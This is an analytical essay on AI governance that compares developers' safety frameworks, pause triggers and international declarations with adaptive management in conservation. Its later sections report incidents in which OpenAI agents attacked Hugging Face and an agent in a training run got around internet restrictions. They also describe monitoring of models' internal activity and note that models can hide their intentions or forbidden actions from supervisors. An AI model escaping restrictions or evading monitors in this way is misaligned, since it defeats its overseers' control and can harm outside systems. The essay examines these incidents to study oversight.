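Whether AI helps a beginner do dangerous biology depends on the beginner as well as the model, so researchers have to experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off.

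For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own in a real laboratory. They got objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the much lower rates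 they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

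The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weak evidence that they gave no help, and even weaker evidence about later models. The AI group got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in its final week. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had been out for two months. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A larger trial would be more precise, but it would probably take longer, so its results would cover models that were even older by publication.

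Fewer people are also willing to go without AI for a study. In METR's second experiment with programmers, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR's raw figures suggest that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment and by 4 percent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect. Because of the missing people and tasks, METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none.

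### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can run a controlled experiment on its customers by giving a new model to a random subset of them and keeping the rest on the old one. Suppose 2.0 percent of users complain about the old model in a given week and 2.2 percent about the new one. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference is about three standard errors, so the developer can be fairly sure it is real. Few managers of natural resources could detect such a small effect.

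A trial like this can miss a problem that nobody has decided to measure, as OpenAI's small trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

Developers can also release a model to different countries or groups on different dates, which is a staircase design even if unintended. If complaints about dependence on a chatbot rise about three months after it arrives in each place, the chatbot is a likelier cause than a news event. To make this comparison, the developer would have to choose the order with it in mind and wait between steps. A few weeks between groups may be enough to catch crashes and rude answers but not a slow change in how people learn or work.

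Staged release reveals much less about a model's effects on society as a whole. Suppose a model raises unemployment by 0.2 percentage points within a year, and other causes make yearly changes in unemployment vary between countries with a standard deviation of about 1 point. By the same formula as for the streams, a comparison of countries that get the model early with countries that get it late would need about 200 in each group to put the effect two standard errors from zero, but the world has only about 195 countries in total.

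More countries wouldn't solve the other problems. The effects would still spread beyond the area under study, as with the Everglades birds. People in a country without the new model can use a rival's, and their employers compete with companies that already have it. A criminal with early access can attack victims anywhere. The supposedly untreated group therefore receives part of the treatment, and the measured difference is smaller than the real effect. Some effects, such as a general loss of trust in photographs, may appear only once nearly everyone has the technology and no untreated group is left.

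### Consent, and the risk of doing nothing

Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board. Their volunteers gave written consent before the study began, and could withdraw and keep the pay they had earned. A developer has to do much less before a public release. Its customers choose to use the product, though few know they are helping to test it, and other people get no choice. If a new model makes it easier to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear part of the risk, including those who have never used AI.

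Gregory and colleagues observe that scientists may judge an experiment a success even when the people who live with its consequences think it failed. The same disagreement is likely when a release goes wrong and the developer says it learned a lot. Gregory and colleagues recommend settling in advance, with the people affected, how much risk is tolerable and which results will stop the trial.

The best reply to the objection about consent is the one Walters gave to critics of experiments, that there is often no safe alternative. Delaying a model could also harm people who haven't consented. Patients could wait longer for a treatment that the model would have helped to find, or defenders of computer networks could lack a tool that attackers will soon have anyway.

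Delay has risks too, but waiting is still more acceptable than releasing a model, because a developer that waits can usually release it later, while a release may do harm that can't be undone. A release also isn't necessarily a useful experiment. Walters and Holling regard every major change in management policy as an experiment with a highly uncertain outcome, but not necessarily a well-designed one. They complained that agencies had begun to call their big projects experiments "even when a scientist would shudder at how poorly they are designed." If a developer releases a model without a written prediction, a comparison group or a rule for stopping, it exposes the public to the risk of an experiment but learns little from it.

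For ordinary faults in hosted models, developers could meet most of these objections with modest effort by publishing their predictions, adding users in stages, and letting someone outside the company stop the process. For the most serious risks, many people would reject even a well-designed trial, just as many reject experiments on an endangered species. Supporters and opponents of such a trial would first have to agree on what counts as harm and how much harm the benefits justify.

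## Do the parties agree on what to aim for?

Adaptive management can't produce agreement on objectives, because managers need it before they start. They use objectives to judge progress and to decide when a disappointing result means they should do something else. Suppose a dam operator releases more water in spring, and the salmon run grows by 5 percent while revenue from electricity falls by 8 percent. A fishing community will call this a success, and a company that buys the power will call it a failure. Even perfect measurements of both effects wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

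In the Interior Department's guide, Williams and colleagues require clear, measurable objectives and warn that adaptive management isn't designed to resolve conflicts about them. Lee, a social scientist who had tried to use the method while working as a decision-maker, went further and concluded that managers should begin only after the disputing parties have agreed on the questions they want answered. He also concluded that people had not used the method this way.

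One of his cases is the Columbia River, where the Northwest Power Planning Council adopted adaptive management in 1984 to organise its efforts to protect and increase salmon. In 1990, litigation under the Endangered Species Act diverted those efforts, and the experiments never got very far. The scientific questions were still good, but people who had not agreed to settle the matter by experiment could go to court instead.

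Lee contrasts this with a fishery off northwest Australia, which he considered the best example of the method so far. Keith Sainsbury, a government scientist, calculated that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The results strongly supported one of his four hypotheses, and the rules changed accordingly after about a decade of work. Sainsbury could do this because the value of the catch was a reasonable measure of success. On the Columbia, economic and environmental values conflicted, so no single measure would have satisfied everyone.

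### Planning and settling

Lee sorts decisions by whether people agree on goals and on causes, using a scheme he adapted from two sociologists. The last column below applies the scheme to AI.

| Agree on ends? | Agree on causes? | How people decide | Lee's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fixed rules | Driving tests | Repairing a security hole that a model has found |
| No | Yes | Bargaining | Budgets | Dividing computing power among countries |
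| Yes | No | Science | Peer review | Stopping models from deceiving their developers |
| No | No | No dependable way | Conserving an inhabited ecosystem | Deciding how fast to build more capable models |

Adaptive management suits people who agree on goals but disagree about cause and effect. Conservation efforts often begin with parties who agree on neither, and Lee describes two ways to proceed. In planning, the parties agree on a goal so abstract that nobody objects, and experts work out how to reach it. The parties then renew their conflict by attacking the experts. In what Lee calls settling, the parties admit they want different things, negotiate objectives they can all support for now, and write down the questions about cause and effect they all want answered. Lee prefers settling, but admits that the parties may have no common ground and that it is often unclear who has the right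 to speak for whom.

### Facts and ends

People who argue about AI risk often disagree about both facts and goals. Suppose two ministers must decide whether to allow a new model that would bring benefits worth 10. The model has a probability p of causing a serious accident, which one minister counts as a loss of 500 and the other as a loss of 2,000. The first minister will allow the model if p is below 2 percent, and the second only if p is below 0.5 percent.

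Good tests can bring their estimates of p together. If the tests show that p is 0.1 percent, both ministers approve the model, and if it is 5 percent, both reject it. If it is 1 percent, they agree on the facts but make different decisions. So people with different goals can sometimes reach the same decision, but only if the evidence falls outside the range where their goals lead to different choices. In AI that range is probably wide, and experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are too far apart to show where in it the true chance lies.

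The parties disagree about pace partly over facts, partly over aims, and partly because they mistrust each other. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Some people oppose a pause because they expect China to carry on, which is a worry about controllability. According to Fortune (2026), a July letter to Washington called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such tools would make it clearer which opponents would accept a slowdown if everyone else slowed down too.

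Governments disagree more openly about what to aim for. At the UN General Assembly, Donald Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. British officials were themselves struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

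The parties also disagree about who benefits. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of computing chips. A government with almost no access to frontier AI may reasonably care more about gaining it than about a small change in the risk of a catastrophe it can't influence.

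The deepest disagreement is about whether to build the most capable systems at all. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Evidence could meet the first condition, but the public could accept that superintelligence was safe and still not want it. Many leaders instead say that winning the AI race is critical to national security and to progress in health, business and technology (Euronews, 2025).

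Opinion polls give some idea of what the public wants. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a February 2026 poll of American voters, in which respondents chose between two opposing statements at a time. Voters across the political spectrum rejected rapid, lightly regulated development. They wanted humans to stay in control, children to be protected from manipulative AI, and companies to be legally liable when their AI does harm.

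The poll is decent evidence of unease, but campaigners published it, and a choice between two statements can exaggerate agreement because few people will pick the one against human control. "Rapid" and "lightly regulated" are also different things, and a voter might welcome fast progress under strict rules. The poll doesn't show what voters would give up either. To set an objective, a government would need to know, for example, how long a delay to a new medicine people would accept in order to halve the chance of a serious accident.

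### How precise the existing objectives are

The closest things to measurable objectives are in law and in developers' safety frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risks as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

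These definitions specify precisely how bad an outcome must be, but not what probability would be low enough. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers design to that figure. When METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, neither had to say whether "low" meant one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, so they could have agreed even if their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

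Agreeing on a number wouldn't by itself make the objective measurable. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe should stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 26 percent. Confirming the target this way would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Objectives therefore have to concern problems that are more common and occur earlier. Speaking in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Developers can also count how often a model does something forbidden in a test, as Anthropic did with its weakened sandbox. But Anthropic has not agreed with anyone outside the company on how low that rate should be, or on how much a lower rate in tests reduces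 the chance of a catastrophe.

### What governments and companies have signed

International statements about AI have multiplied since September, and their supporters agree on a good deal. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. The countries included Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no thresholds.

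On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped the company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

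*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. It also reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

Much of the Paris Call is planning in Lee's sense. The signatories begin with a goal that hardly anyone could oppose, AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They recognise both the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models and the importance of preserving those models' benefits. But they don't say how much of the benefits they would give up to reduce the danger, which is what the dispute over open weights is about.

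Other parts are more concrete. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. An auditor could test whether those mechanisms work and how fast. The signatories also committed to using common evaluation methods, publishing results in a standard format, and agreeing more closely on how to classify incidents. Those are steps toward shared measurements, which people need before they can set shared targets.

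Two later proposals are at an earlier stage, calling for agreement on basics that countries apparently do not yet share. Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The suggested starting point is agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them.

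Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the group next year. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
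- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these has a measure yet, though AISI is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The first guardrail will be the hardest to measure. AISI's leaders wrote in a letter to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

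China is not on the lists of signatories, but some of its officials now use similar language. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it harder to argue that China's leaders don't take the danger seriously. But a government can fear both losing control of AI and a rival developing advanced AI first, and the essay doesn't show which fear will decide China's policy.

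Disagreement between governments is also harder to contain than the disputes over the Columbia River, which ended up in courts that everyone had to obey. Lee points out that conflict needs boundaries that the parties accept as legitimate, and that no higher authority can impose them on sovereign states.

### Is it enough to agree on what to avoid?

One reply is that the parties don't need to agree on everything. People who want AI to cure diseases, win wars or make money, and people who would rather not have it, can all agree that it shouldn't kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept it short so that people could voice concern about the most severe risks without agreeing on the rest.

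Lee's idea of settling supports this reply, because parties who settle can work together on a few objectives while their long-term goals differ. But agreeing on an outcome to avoid only guides a choice if the parties also agree on how much risk of it to tolerate. The Serengeti managers could all have agreed that the wildebeest herd mustn't collapse and still have wanted very different harvests, because each would accept a different risk of collapse. Similarly, two developers could agree to avoid extinction even though one would accept a 1 percent chance of it and the other only one in a million.

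Banning an action avoids this problem. According to CoinGeek, campaigners for international "red lines" have given examples such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons launches and on the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disable critical infrastructure. Nobody has to estimate a probability to know whether a government has let an AI system control a launch. The campaigners wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but endorsed no particular ones. Such bans are useful, but the parties still need an objective to choose among the actions that remain, including how fast to develop the next model.

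Agreement on what to avoid is enough for adaptive management when the bad outcome happens often enough to be counted and hardly anyone wants more of it. Examples are AI agents breaking into real computers during tests, models hiding forbidden actions from their supervisors, and filters that stop working without anyone noticing. Nvidia and people who want to ban superintelligence could both support a target for each of these that falls over time, and could use it to judge whether a safeguard had worked.

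They would probably still disagree about whether success was a reason to go faster. A target for the number of break-ins can't settle that, so they would need to negotiate it separately or leave it to elected governments. Lee also warned that people who fear the "wrong" answer can usually interfere with an experiment enough to prevent a reliable result. AI developers are well placed to interfere, because they run many of the tests on their own models and decide how much of the results to publish.

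## Are institutions bound to act on results?

A developer that runs its own tests can ignore the results. Adaptive management works only if somebody has to act on them, so lists of its conditions cover the institution as well as the system it manages.

In the Interior guide, Williams and colleagues say that adaptive management needs an institution that will still exist when the results come in. Some programs failed because the bodies running them dissolved before anyone could apply what they had learned. Funding also has to last, because monitoring continues for as long as the program does, though leaders often expect costs to fall soon after it starts. Managers also need the legal and practical freedom to change course.

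According to Gregory and colleagues, the passive form of adaptive management often decays into trial and error, in which managers have only vague hypotheses, update their data haphazardly and, in the worst cases, change nothing essential about what they do. Lee points to incentives, since organisations reward managers for pursuing their objectives steadfastly, whereas good scientists notice a surprise and follow it up.

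### Willingness and commitment

Most managers are willing to change course if something goes wrong, but committed managers have decided in advance which result will require a change (the trigger), what the change will be and who has to make it. At the salmon farms in New Zealand, the company had to cut the feed if monitoring showed too much enrichment of the seabed.

By the time a bad result arrives, the developer has spent the money and customers are waiting, and there is usually an innocent explanation, such as a faulty test. People who would have agreed a month earlier that this result should stop a release can now find reasons to go ahead.

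The earlier example of a release test shows what this costs. A model is safe with probability 0.9, a safe release gains 10 and an unsafe one loses 200. The test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models and misses 10 percent of unsafe ones. A developer that releases only the models that pass can expect 6.55. Suppose it also releases a share r of the models that fail. Releasing all of them would gain 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from the safe ones and lose 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 on the unsafe ones, so the plan is worth

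6.55 − 17.55r

| Share of failed models released anyway | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.55 |
| 10% | about 4.8 |
| 37% | about 0 |
| 100% | −11 |

At 37 percent, the developer does no better than if it had never released anything. At 100 percent, it does just as badly as it would without a test, because the result never changes its decision.

The formula assumes that the developer picks at random which failures to ignore. A developer with good evidence that a failure was a false alarm would gain by overriding the test. A developer that overrides the test when a model is especially profitable, or when a rival is close, does not gain in this way, because neither fact makes the model safer.

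### Ducks and salmon

In the duck program, the Fish and Wildlife Service must make a decision every year, because nobody may hunt ducks in the United States until it opens a season. The same procedure that recommended liberal rules for mallards in 2024 recommended restrictive ones for scaup, and any scaup hunters who disliked the result had no separate procedure to appeal to.

The Northwest Power Planning Council adopted adaptive management on the Columbia River without that kind of authority. Gregory and colleagues write that the experiments affected farmers, industry, fishers and Native American tribes, seriously interfered with some local businesses, needed the cooperation of several regulatory agencies, and could have put endangered salmon at grave risk. According to at least some participants, many of the critical questions the Council faced in 1984 were still unresolved years later.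 Lee observes that even parties with little power can cause enough delay in a dispute to frustrate an experiment. The Columbia program therefore failed mostly before it had results to act on.

An AI company resembles the Service more than the Council, because its leaders can stop a training run or a release without asking anyone. But its default is the opposite of the Service's, since training continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

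### What the safety frameworks require

Safety frameworks were supposed to specify which results would trigger action. In an early account of the idea, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development and plans to update the policies over time.

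Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has thresholds for four dangers:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- models that people rely on heavily and that could carry out serious sabotage;
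- models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

For each danger, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and a published report with outside review. It makes no general promise to stop if it can't make the argument.

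OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is stricter on paper. OpenAI says it will not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What must follow a trigger | The company's planned protections and a published risk assessment | Sufficient safeguards before release, and at Critical during development |
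| When it must delay | In certain competitive situations | Until the safeguards are sufficient |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board |

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds below them to leave time to prepare. It requires a written safety case before the general release of any model that has reached one of these levels. Company bodies judge whether the case is adequate.

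At all three developers, the people who judge the result work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic's Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, but it gets a vote on a risk assessment only when the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models would pose the risk anyway. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and their comments may come after the decision.

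### Allowances for rivals

Anthropic promises to delay a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

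Anthropic's policy doesn't cover cases where a close rival has poor safeguards, or where Anthropic can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are. Delay would have the greatest drawbacks in these cases, and they may well be the usual ones. Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally advanced, and outsiders have trouble judging either company's safeguards. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover.

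OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them.

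These clauses are a reasonable answer to the problem of controllability, since one company stopping by itself may not prevent the harm. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careless enough for the exception to apply, and it has a strong interest in deciding that they are.

### How the rules have changed

Anthropic publishes a change log with its policy, so anyone can follow the amendments.

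| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its security had to withstand |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrote the policy and separated the company's plans from its advice to the industry |
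| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the automated-research threshold and its freedom to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised the automated-research threshold again and required disclosure of redactions |

The largest change came in February. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the company dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative", although it adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and that it introduced regular risk reports and a list of public but non-binding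 safety goals.

Several amendments came just as a rule was about to matter. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying that standard to a model. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) online change log, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated-research threshold. It admitted that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

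The timing may be innocent, since people often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they have to apply it. Anthropic argued that the insiders it excluded had little bearing on the risks in question, and that those risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. But a company that relaxed its rules whenever they became inconvenient would also amend them at such moments, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

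The automated-research threshold shows how hard it can be to write a good trigger. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automation. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before.

The July revision clarified this wording. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Its reason was that the trend might well continue without accelerating. This is sensible, but it makes the trigger narrower than some readers would have expected, and Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. METR later thought it plausible that the July models had already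 crossed the threshold, as described earlier.

Some changes have made Anthropic more accountable. The Trust gained powers in April, and outsiders can now see where the company has cut something from a report. In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. Anthropic didn't have to persuade an outside regulator to allow the extension, though one might have accepted its reason.

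### OpenAI's two pauses

The best evidence that AI developers will act on bad results comes from OpenAI this summer and autumn. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause: an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in hacking.

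Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided one by one which kinds of work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold.

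OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems, so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to give a model internet access. It also extended its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

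The resulting stop rule is a real trigger. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the alert is about a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. As in the duck program, the activity is not supposed to continue by default.

A trigger can work only if the monitor detects the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI knew this and had designed its training to make a model less likely to hide its intentions in that reasoning. The rule also allows about an hour between detection and the pause. That is much less than the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to beat AISI's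 hardest network, but an agent could still do some damage in that time.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The framework had never required the company to keep a Critical model off the market, only to have safeguards that its own leadership considered sufficient.

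The second pause began on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that during the pause the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar".

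This incident came only about a month after OpenAI had described its new controls, so the August fixes were not good enough. The next ones went further:

- Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.
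- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use, an "aspirational north star".

This is recognisably adaptive management. The company monitored, acted, found that its first correction had failed and made a stronger one. It had to give up something valuable for each correction.

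But OpenAI decided for itself how serious each incident was, how long to pause and when the problem was fixed, and had published no criteria beforehand for restarting. Both incidents were also fairly easy to recognise. A company that stops when its agents break into someone else's computers may not stop for an ambiguous test result.

### What stopping costs

OpenAI says the August security work caused great cost and delay to its frontier research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause hurt it competitively and argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

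Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report. METR later found that report's methods inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

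Anthropic also rewrote its policy because of competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Investors could add to the pressure. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, as it prepared to go public. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing toward AI that can build its own successors.

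On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is decent evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because it was close to a stock listing and had good commercial reasons not to. It is not evidence of commitment, because Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause nine months earlier and can end this pause when it likes. The pause also covers only general release, and a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it.

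### What governments can require

Companies also have some obligations that they didn't write themselves. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could tell the public whether a company kept its promises. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company with a bad audit would face embarrassment, and perhaps White House pressure, rather than a legal order to stop.

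California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

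After a bad result, California requires a developer to report certain incidents and do what its framework promises, so a developer that makes strong promises has more to lose than one that makes weak ones. The leading companies also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California law and the European rules, and Anthropic says it handles these requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

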